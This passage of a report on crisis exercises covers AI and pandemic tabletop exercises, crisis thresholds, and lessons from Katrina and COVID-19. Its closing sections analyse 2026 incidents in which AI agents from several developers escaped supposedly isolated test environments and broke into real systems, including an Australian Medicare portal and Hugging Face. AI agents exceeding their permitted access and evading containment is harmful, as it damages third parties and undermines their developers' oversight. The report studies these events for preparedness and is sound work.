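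All four groups wanted to disconnect the systems most at risk, but they didn't know which systems those were and doubted that the government could disconnect them. They resorted to the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. A president could learn from such a list that healthcare matters, but not which hospitals to disconnect or what would happen to their patients.

The groups also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but couldn't agree on what the public should do. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

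The number of groups that raised a problem doesn't reliably show how important it was. All four groups recommended responses that required coordination with companies and other countries, but only one pointed out that uncontrolled AI agents in the world's telecoms networks could have made normal communication unreliable. If that group was right, the other three might have been unable to communicate their plans to anyone.

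The players' backgrounds also matter. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of them were in the fourth session. The third session had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Many of the participants who said that the United States had not done the thinking needed for a response plan were therefore researchers judging the government from outside.

RAND's Viral Uplift series was larger, with ten sessions and 119 participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants debated whether AI makes an existing biological danger somewhat worse or changes it completely, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people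 most likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help with natural outbreaks. The exercise couldn't measure how quickly current surveillance would detect the virus, because an expert told participants about it.

In a third RAND scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), China launches a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A leading American company then claims that it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Over six runs, participants had to judge whether such claims were true, and how urgently they wanted to act depended partly on what they took AGI to mean. A government without its own testers could make a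 serious mistake here or in the FlowGPT scenario, because this company had a reason to exaggerate what its model could do and FlowGPT's developer had a reason to play down the risks.

### Exercises with companies and emergency services

The US government's first AI exercise with industry was more practical than RAND's scenarios. On 13 June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought more than 50 AI experts from government and business to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. For four hours they worked through how their organisations would share information and respond after a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. OpenAI, Nvidia, the FBI and the National Security Agency took part, and CyberScoop (2024) lists cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand as observers. A CISA official quoted in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds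 for first AI attack simulation* (2024) said the incident explored "threats we are seeing now".

CISA used what it learned to write a playbook, a guide to who should share what with whom. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, a second exercise tested a draft with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. CISA reports that about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. Testing the draft was sensible because people are more likely to notice gaps in a guide, such as a missing phone number, when they try to follow it than when they only read it.

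CISA (2025) released the playbook on 14 January. It is voluntary, so during an incident the government would still depend on companies to volunteer information. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration* notes that the playbook leaves out AI safety concerns involving risks to life, health and property. If criminals tampered with the AI that a hospital uses to read scans, the playbook would help the hospital's supplier tell CISA about the break-in, but dealing with the danger to patients would require a different plan.

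Other exercises have involved local responders. On 30 January 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, met emergency services in Fairfax County, Virginia, to discuss how AI could delay their responses or undermine public trust in them. *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025), the group's press release, quotes its director calling the discussions a wake-up call but doesn't identify any procedure that failed, so outsiders can't check whether the county has fixed anything since.

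That April, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, simulated a possible loss of control at an AI company, with participants playing US agencies and foreign governments. One participant, quoted in the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), said that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events, and that writing one to cover all possible threats seemed impossible. That spring, Canada's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, also held a full-day exercise with people from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes the findings as preliminary, but recommends that governments start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately.

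### When does an incident become a crisis?

The European officials asked for thresholds agreed in advance, and a simple example shows what choosing one involves. Imagine a country where ordinary criminals disable an average of two hospitals a week, and the attacks are independent of one another. The chance that they disable k hospitals in a given week is:

P(k) = 2ᵏ × e⁻² / k!

If ministers declare a crisis whenever five or more hospitals go down in a week, ordinary crime will cause a false alarm in 5.3% of weeks, or nearly three times a year. If they raise the threshold to eight, false alarms will occur about once in 17 years. These figures assume that attacks are independent, but hospitals share suppliers, so false alarms would be more common in practice.

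The higher threshold also costs time. If an AI-enabled campaign doubles the weekly number of disabled hospitals every two days, the number rises from five to eight in:

2 × log₂(8/5) ≈ 1.4 days

Ministers might accept that delay to avoid dozens of false alarms. They could also use both thresholds, so that the right officials would meet within an hour once five hospitals were disabled, and ministers would release emergency money and staff at eight. A false alarm would then waste little more than a meeting.

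A threshold like this is based on the number of disabled hospitals rather than the number of AI-enabled attacks because responders may not know at first that AI is involved. In Robot Insurgency, the groups didn't learn that AI agents were responsible until a week into the crisis. A rule that required proof of AI involvement would have delayed their response while the damage spread.

Agreeing on the numerical threshold early also makes it harder for ministers to avoid an awkward decision. Once they know that a crisis involves a model they paid for, they have a reason to call it a routine problem. A year earlier, when nobody knows whose model will be involved, they have less reason to choose a convenient threshold.

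Thresholds have weaknesses too. Attackers who learn the threshold could stay just below it, and a slow rise in fraud might never cross any weekly limit. Thresholds also depend on hospitals reporting attacks promptly, which some will avoid doing. Officials therefore need the power to declare a crisis before the country reaches the threshold, but they must not be able to ignore the threshold once the country has passed it.

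### The same gaps in 1995

RAND had already used the Day After method on cyberattacks thirty years earlier. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, ran an exercise six times in the first half of 1995 with senior national security officials and people from the telecoms and computer industries. The scenario was a conflict with Iran over Saudi Arabia around the year 2000, in which computer networks in the United States were also vulnerable. Some of the findings look familiar:

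| Problem | RAND's cyber exercises, 1995 | Robot Insurgency, 2025 | European exercises, published 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the crisis | No adequate way to tell an attack from an accident | No quick way to find out who or what was attacking | No agreed point at which attacks become a national crisis |
| Knowing what is exposed | No assessment of which key systems were vulnerable | No list of the infrastructure most at risk | No baseline for critical infrastructure |
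| Working with companies | No single office in charge of the response and of coordination with industry | AI expertise mostly in private companies | Reliance on the developer's account of its model |
| Shutting systems down | Doubts that it would work or was even possible | Wanted for selected systems, but the means were lacking | Restricting access to the AI model was one proposal |

The exercises may have produced similar findings partly because governments have left the same gaps open for thirty years. That can't fully explain the similarity, since CISA, which coordinates the security of America's critical infrastructure, didn't exist in 1995. The method itself may also tend to produce these findings. Almost any group that has to respond to a confusing attack within a few hours will ask who did it and what to protect, and will wish it had a plan. RAND or RAND Europe ran all three sets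 of exercises, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated teams would be.

Taking part can also change people's views. Molander and colleagues observed that participants almost always came to see the problem as more serious during the exercise. They may have learned something or been reacting to several hours of an alarming story. Asking them again six months later would help to tell these explanations apart.

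### What people brought and what the organisers wrote

Some findings follow from how the scenario was designed. Smith and colleagues withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so participants unsurprisingly wanted to know it. Shamir and colleagues made the government a sponsor of FlowGPT, so participants found it hard to act against the developer. These findings usefully illustrate what could go wrong, but they aren't evidence that a real government would face the same situation.

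Other findings depend on what participants knew before they arrived. If a senior German official says during an exercise that no agency has assessed how exposed the country's power stations are to AI-enabled attacks, she is making a claim about the real country, not the scenario. This is closer to an interview than to an experiment, and her statement is more reliable if she runs the relevant agency. She may still be wrong, because a colleague may have a classified assessment that she has never seen. An auditor with access to government files could check whether one exists.

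Girven, who works on the RAND series, describes it as a way to add structured feedback to a policy area that is still largely speculative. But the feedback comes from other people in the exercise, so if the group decides to isolate a data centre, nobody finds out whether the centre's staff would respond. The organisers also write the second turn beforehand, so its events happen whatever the group decides in the first turn, and participants can't discover whether a better decision would have prevented them.

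For the same reason, an exercise can't estimate how often a response would succeed. Suppose that ministers sensibly decide to divert ambulances from a disabled hospital. The order has to reach the right manager, who needs the authority to carry it out, the ambulance crews have to receive the message, and the next hospital needs free beds. If each of these four steps works nine times in ten, independently of the others, the chance that all of them work is:

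0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

The tabletop exercise tests only the ministers' decision. They could perform perfectly in every session, and a third of the diversions would still fail.

Small numbers limit even what can be said about the discussions. The problem of thresholds came up in all three European sessions. If those had been a random sample of cabinets, the lowest true rate p at which three out of three would still happen at least 5% of the time is:

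p³ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.37

The result would therefore be compatible with only 37% of cabinets having this problem. The sample was also not random, since the organisers chose the countries. In 1993, Millot and colleagues wrote that they had deliberately sought out their participants and claimed no statistical relevance for their findings.

Despite these limits, the exercises are still useful for finding gaps. A government can discover in one session that two ministers each believe they are in charge, and it can correct that the next day without knowing how many other governments have the same problem.

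### Comparing groups with and without a plan

Smith and colleagues plan to repeat scenarios while giving participants some of what they lacked before. In one version, participants might be able to identify the attacker quickly, and in another they might receive a ready-made response plan to criticise. If the organisers assigned groups to these versions at random, they could learn whether participants benefit from the things they ask for.

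Suppose that groups without an agreed crisis threshold take an average of 40 minutes to make their first decision, groups with one take 25, and times within each set vary with a standard deviation of 12 minutes. With n groups in each set, the standard error of the difference is 12 × √(2/n):

- two groups each: 12 minutes
- five groups each: about 7.6 minutes
- eight groups each: 6 minutes

The difference of 15 minutes would be hard to distinguish from chance with two groups in each set. With five in each, it would be about twice its standard error, which is borderline. RAND ran Viral Uplift ten times, so an experiment with ten groups is practical. Researchers should also record what the groups decide, because deciding in 25 minutes doesn't help a group that chooses the wrong response.

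A follow-up would cost even less. A year later, RAND Europe and its partners could ask officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France whether they had agreed on a threshold, named the person who would declare a crisis, and assessed which hospitals and power stations were most exposed. If the officials had done none of these things, repeating the exercise would probably reveal nothing new.

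## What past exercises showed about real readiness

Sometimes the event simulated in an exercise happens before the exercise is repeated. Officials in Louisiana planned for a catastrophic hurricane 13 months before Katrina. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic about three years before COVID-19, and the United States did so five months before. In all three cases, participants had identified much of what later went wrong, so the records show how far governments act on problems their own exercises identify.

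### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state and local agencies spent eight days planning for "Hurricane Pam", a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans and killed 67,000 people. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Katrina, explains that planners normally write a plan and then test it. This group had only six weeks to prepare, so it used the exercise to write the plan. A contractor turned the notes into a 120-page draft within two weeks.

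The draft had large gaps. To save money, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had made the planners drop six topics, including evacuation before the storm, which officials thought other plans covered. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports that Senator Susan Collins criticized the cuts, saying they also led the states to simulate a less severe storm. Hurricanes were not a priority at the time. According to PBS (2006), only two of more than 200 homeland security exercises listed for 2004 dealt with them.

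FEMA postponed a follow-up session in September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of what it eventually committed to the project. When participants finally discussed transport in July 2005, they judged their planning for it to be less than 10% done. They wanted 600 buses in place 50 hours before a storm struck, but a FEMA official thought that moving 75,000 people a day would take 5,000, so the group had not settled how many buses it needed. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August. Katrina struck two days later, and no level of government had arranged the buses.

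The response partly reflected how far the planning had got. Rescuers followed Pam's method of taking people to the nearest dry ground, where others were supposed to pick them up and drive them to medical triage centres. The rescuers saved thousands, but the onward transport often did not come, and some people waited for days without food or water. The rescues had been planned and the transport had not, which suggests that planning helped, though buses may simply have been harder to find than boats in a flooded city.

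The contractor's president argued that even the unfinished plans saved lives. She had an interest in saying so, but some independent evidence supports her view. A day before the storm struck, FEMA's night staff searched the Pam plan and found federal tasks that nobody had started. The plan was useful as a checklist, but a day was too short to complete many of the tasks.

### Exercise Cygnus and COVID-19

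Over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus. It simulated four meetings of COBR, the British government's crisis committee, in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, the pandemic would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The official report listed 22 lessons and concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

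The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) describes how a committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017 without mentioning that conclusion. The committee asked for a new board to oversee improvements, then never met again. The board was supposed to finish its work by early 2018, but it missed the deadline and did not meet for a year from November 2018. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring.

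By June 2020, the government had still not fully acted on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus. Officials had drafted emergency legislation and done some work on managing deaths. They had not finished planning for extra capacity in health and social care, even though Cygnus had shown how much support care homes would need if hospitals moved patients into them. In spring 2020, English hospitals moved patients into care homes, often without testing them first.

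Several witnesses blamed delays in pandemic work on Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away. The Inquiry accepted that this caused delays but found that the work would have been late anyway. Oliver Dowden, a former Cabinet Office minister, argued that Yellowhammer had made the government "match fit" by adding about 15,000 staff, whom it could redeploy in the pandemic. The extra staff probably did help, but they could not quickly make up for years without a plan for social care.

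Even if Britain had implemented all 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus, it would still have had no way to contain a new virus. The exercise began in week seven of a simulated pandemic, so participants never practised stopping the virus from spreading, and no British exercise before 2020 had included mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns.

In February 2016, a smaller exercise called Alice came closer to the Covid-19 pandemic by simulating an outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. The simulated outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing on South Korea's recent outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone and completed neither of these two. In September 2020, it acknowledged that understanding Asian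 countries' responses earlier might have helped it start building testing systems sooner.

The Inquiry believes that Britain would have been far better prepared if it had run better exercises and acted on the lessons. This is plausible, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. South Korea built its testing network after a real MERS outbreak, which probably did more to persuade its politicians to spend money than an exercise would have.

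Famous exercises also give too gloomy a picture, because a weakness that gets fixed rarely leads to a public inquiry. An exercise in March 2015 showed that four English hospitals could each cope with one Ebola patient but would struggle with several. Shortly afterwards, the health service set up a programme that added four treatment centres for dangerous airborne diseases, with eight beds in total. This was a sensible response to a small outbreak but of little use in a pandemic.

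### Crimson Contagion

From 13 to 16 August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which a new strain of bird flu spread from person to person around the world. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part. In the scenario, 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill, according to HuffPost, which was relaying a report in *The New York Times*.

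HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) warned that the department was supposed to lead the pandemic response but could not assign tasks to other departments. HHS also lacked money and would immediately need more than $10 billion for vaccines and other supplies. American factories could not make enough masks, needles or medicines, and the country could not count on imports because other countries would need them too.

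HHS completed the report in January 2020. It declared COVID-19 a public health emergency on 31 January, according to GAO's *Biodefense* (2021). *The New York Times* reported that the administration had done little about many of the exercise's lessons. Five months was too short to build a mask industry, so it is fairer to criticise the government for not doing what it could have done in weeks, such as ordering supplies or deciding who was in charge.

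The expected shortages of masks and other equipment then occurred. The majority report of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) found that the initial federal response did not reflect the severity of the crisis and failed to limit the spread of COVID-19 effectively.

Some of the other obstacles were easier to overcome. HHS had expected FEMA's disaster fund to be unavailable because the law did not define an influenza pandemic as a major disaster. In March 2020 the president declared a national emergency under the same law, and Congress approved $8.3 billion in emergency funding. The exercise had correctly identified a legal uncertainty, but it could not show how politicians would resolve it under pressure.

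Few outsiders could have pressed either country to act on its lessons. HHS instructed that unattended copies of the report be kept in a locked container, and released it to the public only in September 2020, after a freedom of information request. In Britain, the association representing local councils obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020.

### Do exercises improve performance?

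These cases can't show whether an exercise improves a response, because nobody knows how the same officials would have done without it. Research on emergency exercises doesn't settle the question either. Reviews, including a 2017 review of health emergency exercises by Elena Skryabina and colleagues, find that studies have mostly measured participants' knowledge and confidence, often by asking them before and after the exercise. Few studies compare participants with similar people who did not take part.

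A little evidence comes from real emergencies. After the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, Skryabina and colleagues surveyed hospital staff who had responded, and those who had previously taken part in an exercise said they felt better prepared. They may well have been, but feeling prepared doesn't show that they treated patients faster, and staff who join exercises may be more experienced to begin with.

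A fairer test would be easy to arrange for a common emergency. Researchers could choose 20 of 40 hospitals at random to practise working without computers in the spring, and have the other 20 practise in the autumn. In the summer, they could give all 40 the same unannounced test and compare how many patients each hospital treated.

### Why two teams of evaluators may disagree

American emergency managers commonly score exercises with the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, which FEMA runs. Evaluators watch people carry out a task and give one of four ratings:

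| Rating | What it means |
|---|---|
| Performed without challenges (P) | The team achieved the objective, followed its plans and caused no extra danger or trouble for others |
| Performed with some challenges (S) | The same, but evaluators saw ways to work better or faster |
| Performed with major challenges (M) | The team achieved the objective but departed from its plans, disrupted other work or put people at extra risk |
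| Unable to be performed (U) | The team did not achieve the objective |

Suppose a hospital takes 50 minutes to divert its ambulances. An evaluator in the control room hears a sensible decision and gives an S. Another at the ambulance entrance sees a patient waiting in a corridor and gives an M because the delay put the patient at risk. If the objective was to divert ambulances "promptly", with no time limit, a third could reasonably give a U. Setting a time limit beforehand would remove some of this disagreement, as would placing evaluators in both locations.

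Even a high rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two teams rate the same 20 tasks and agree on 14 of them, or 70%. If each team gives an S to 60% of tasks, a P to 20% and an M to 20%, they would often agree by chance:

chance agreement = 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44%

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for this, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

kappa = (0.70 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.46

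The teams are less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If a hospital's rating rises from M to S the following year, that may be because different evaluators rated it.

The findings also depend on when evaluators ask. During Crimson Contagion, three of the 12 states reported that they did not understand how the federal government would distribute vaccines and stockpiled supplies. At a meeting afterwards, nearly all 12 said so. The other states may have noticed the problem late, or found it easier to admit once another state had.

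### Counting what a second exercise confirms

As with authorised attacks on banks, the share of recommendations that a government has carried out and then retested is more informative than the fact that it held an exercise. As a hypothetical example, suppose an exercise produces 20 recommendations, and a year later departments report that they have closed 12. A second exercise tests eight of those 12 and confirms that five of the changes work:

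reported progress = 12/20 = 60%

verified progress = 5/20 = 25%

The four closed recommendations that nobody tested may also work, so the true figure could be as high as 9 of 20, or 45%. It can't be 60%, because three of the changes failed.

Reported progress for Cygnus was 36%, but this was never verified because nobody repeated the exercise before COVID-19 arrived. The same problems, including testing, isolation and extra hospital capacity, had come up repeatedly in British exercises since 2003. Auditors could count such repeated findings with very little effort.

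Departments could still manipulate the verified share by writing easy recommendations, such as updating a list of phone numbers. Publishing the recommendations would make this obvious. The second exercise should use different staff and a changed scenario, so nobody can succeed by remembering last year's answers. An exercise can't test some recommendations, such as changing a law, but an auditor can check those by reading the law.

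### What Exercise Pegasus has reported so far

Britain's newest pandemic exercise, Pegasus, covers the early stages that Cygnus left out. A minister described it as the largest pandemic simulation in the country's history, involving every government department, the devolved governments and representatives of local emergency planners (Parallel Parliament, 2025). On three days in September and October 2025, participants worked through the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026.

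The UK Government has used early findings from the exercise in its new *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, where it promises the full report in winter 2026. The Inquiry had recommended publishing a report within three months of an exercise's end and an action plan within six. If the exercise ended with the recovery phase, a December report would be only slightly late, but its findings on containment would be more than a year old.

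The new strategy also replaces the 2011 influenza strategy. Updating that strategy was one of the tasks left unfinished after Cygnus, and it took more than nine years. The government describes the new strategy as a programme for building capabilities by 2030, not a plan for responding to a pandemic.

Officials are already reporting progress on the Inquiry's recommendations. In June 2025 the UK Government (2025) marked one of them "closed", although it calls for reports to Parliament at least every three years and so can never be finished. In response to the recommendation to hold regular exercises, the action the Scottish Government promised in *Regular Response Exercises* (2026) was to take part in Pegasus. Neither entry shows whether Britain could now contain a new virus. If the government keeps to the recommended three years between exercises, the next one is due by 2028, and until then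 the public must rely on departments' own reports of what they have fixed.

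## The AI incidents of 2026 as unplanned tests

Between April and July 2026, AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI broke into computer systems that their developers did not intend them to enter. Because the incidents were unplanned, the people who had to respond were not told in advance what would happen or when. Some of them left dated records, which show how long a breach went unnoticed (detection), how long the affected organisation then waited to hear about it (notification) and how long it took to close the weakness (containment).

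### The Medicare portal

The fullest record comes from Australia, where an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme run by Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

| Australian Eastern time | Event | Time since the previous step |
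|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | At least 29 days |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Agency staff see the email | 35½ hours |
| 15 September, 6 p.m. | The agency takes the portal offline | About 4 days |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 4 days |
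| 24 September | The government tells the public | 5 days |

OpenAI's email came just under 83 days after the breach. Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, which would make the wait 84 days. That count uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date, 10 September, for the email.

The portal stayed open for about 89 days after the breach, and 83 of them had passed before OpenAI sent its email. Blaming the company for all 83 would be unfair, because Services Australia could have noticed the intruder itself at any time but didn't. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without the email. The agency's own detection time therefore has no end date, so an average that included only breaches found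 by their victims would leave this one out.

The 29 days after 12 August are harder to excuse. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon told the hearing that the company had since learned to inform people even when it had only partial information. OpenAI also missed a chance to tell the government when Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, though Altman may not have known about the breach.

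### What the government did with the warning

OpenAI sent its email to a public address for cybersecurity tips, which Services Australia checks in a "daily sweep". The email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning and was still unread on Friday afternoon, so Thursday's sweep either took place before the email arrived or missed it. The agency has a security operations centre that works around the clock, but its analysts couldn't investigate the warning until somebody opened the email.

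In their trial of SCAF on Australia, Gandhi and colleagues had recorded round-the-clock national coordination and real-time sharing of data on threats. Both may work well, but the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, heard about the breach only on 15 September, more than five days after the email. It contacted OpenAI's Australian staff the next day and helped arrange a call with the company's security team in San Francisco for 22 September. As in the European tabletop exercises, officials had to rely on the developer's account of what its model had done.

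Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, which was reasonable by the usual standard. ITPro reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names but no personal records. By comparison, a 2024 attack on the prescription service MediSecure exposed the information of about 12.9 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But a rating based only on damage leaves out novelty. This may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, and the AI Safety Institute would have wanted to know about it even if the agent had found nothing of value. Services Australia had still not contacted the institute on the ninth day, when a ministerial adviser asked about it by text message.

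The loss formula from earthquake engineering would miss the breach too, because the portal kept working until officials switched it off.

Earlier assessments of Services Australia had found weaknesses, though not exactly the ones that mattered in this incident. IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings* describes a 2024 report by the national auditor, which judged the design of the agency's incident response procedures only "partly effective". A later audit, covered in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, found that between July 2019 and June 2025 the agency processed 27% of its confirmed data breaches within the required time. The agency's staff confirmed the weakness and closed the portal about four days after they read the email, including a weekend, which was faster than an official who had read both audits would have expected. One incident can't establish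 whether the auditors' findings predict performance.

The portal also fits a more familiar indicator, because Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes it as a dated legacy system. The responsible minister has asked for its data to move to a newer, better-protected site. This is adaptation in the sense used earlier, since the government is replacing the weak system instead of restoring it. The government had told agencies to deal with such problems only weeks before the breach. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that a mandatory advisory in May 2026 warned that frontier AI was shortening the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it from days to hours, and told agencies to get security basics right first.

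### Hugging Face and the other test breaches

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that its agents had obtained, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because somebody had used them in the attack.

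So the victim had begun containing the attack before OpenAI knew about it, even though OpenAI had the earlier warning. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May, 46 days before the attack began, an internal team had noticed models reaching the internet from a supposedly isolated test environment. OpenAI later accepted that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A more useful measure of detection would be the time from the first warning to a decision by someone with the authority to stop the tests, since OpenAI's detection was excellent if measured only by when somebody first noticed something odd.

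OpenAI argues in its technical report that the guardrails in its commercial products would have identified the activity as unsafe. The company had disabled some safeguards for the tests to measure what the models could do. Its claim is plausible, but it is a prediction, because the guardrails were off. An outside tester could check it by running the guardrails on the recorded activity.

Less is public about the other two cases. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Google confirmed around 19 September that its Gemini model had done something similar in May. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian report on the Medicare breach, says that Gemini got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

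| Incident | Breach | First public account or confirmation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 5 days from the start |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic, 30 July | 3–4 months from the earliest |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | Australian government, 24 September | 97 days |
| Gemini test | May | Google, about 19 September | 3½–4½ months |

Hugging Face, which found its own intruder, told the public within days. The Australian government took two weeks to do so after receiving OpenAI's email, so most of the 97 days had passed before it knew anything. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that public knowledge of an incident depends more on the victim's ability to detect an intruder than on the developer's willingness to report one.

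The late disclosures have also made it harder to tell which incident came first. The Ukrainian report calls the Gemini incident the first known case of an AI model leaving a controlled test and entering real systems, but if Anthropic's earliest breach took place in April, it happened before the Gemini incident.

### Two defences that held

AISI reported a more encouraging result in August. In its test runs, fake identities pressured an open-source maintainer (the person who decides which changes go into a shared program) to accept malicious code, and the maintainer rejected it. Maintainers can defend against this pressure without recognising AI if they review a stranger's code equally carefully however many people, real or fake, vouch for it. But one refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would refuse, particularly tired volunteers who get such requests every week.

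The Australian documents also describe a failed attempt that attracted much less attention than the breach. Before the agent turned to the Medicare portal, it tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When the government announced the breach in September, Marles said the agent's contact with three other sites, including the institute's, appeared "entirely normal". The institute's defences may therefore have stopped an AI agent without any minister knowing they had been tested.

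To measure how well defences work, researchers need records of failed attempts as well as breaches. The public record might show only that an agent got into one government site. If the agent tried 50 sites, the defences held 98% of the time, but if it tried two, they held half the time.

### Why more reports may not mean more incidents

OpenAI found the Medicare breach through a review of billions of past test and training runs, which it began after the attack on Hugging Face. Without that review, far fewer incidents would be on record for June 2026. OpenAI has told the Australian inquiry that it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It has also said that the review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day.

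The number of incidents that reach the public is roughly:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose 100 incidents occur in one year, companies detect 20% of them, and half of the detected incidents become public. The public learns of 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10. The next year only 80 incidents occur, but companies detect 60% and disclose three-quarters of those, so the public learns of 80 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 36. Reports have more than tripled while incidents have fallen by a fifth.

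Companies that search less will also look safer. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian hearing that the company had found no cases involving Australian government websites. That is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic searched as thoroughly as OpenAI did, so a regulator would have to ask how each company searched before comparing their results.

Victims also have reasons to keep incidents quiet. The tabled messages show that the security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Officials may need a few days to fix a weakness before criminals hear about it, but the same request could keep an embarrassing incident out of the record for months.

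### What incident databases could add

Public databases currently depend largely on what the press finds out. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* lists five reports for the Medicare breach and five for a 2025 case in which academics found apparently invented references in a consultancy's A$439,000 report for the government. The number of reports evidently doesn't measure how serious a case is, so an index shouldn't use it as a weight.

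A database would be more useful for measuring resilience if each entry recorded when the breach began, when each party noticed it, when the victim was first told and when somebody fixed the weakness. Researchers could then publish median delays, as Mandiant does for ordinary intrusions. They would need to account for entries with missing dates, since the slowest cases are the most likely to be unfinished.

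Two independent sources of reports would even allow a rough estimate of what is missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose that developers find 40 incidents in their own logs, victims independently find 30, and 12 incidents are on both lists:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so about 42 went undetected. The estimate will be too low if some incidents are conspicuous enough for both sides to find, as the attack on Hugging Face was, because they enlarge the overlap. It also fails if the second list only records whom the developers notified. The Medicare breach would belong only on OpenAI's list.

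### What a duty to report would change

The Medicare case could not test a notification duty because none existed. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged they could choose whether to tell victims about breaches by their agents, and said they would welcome a law.

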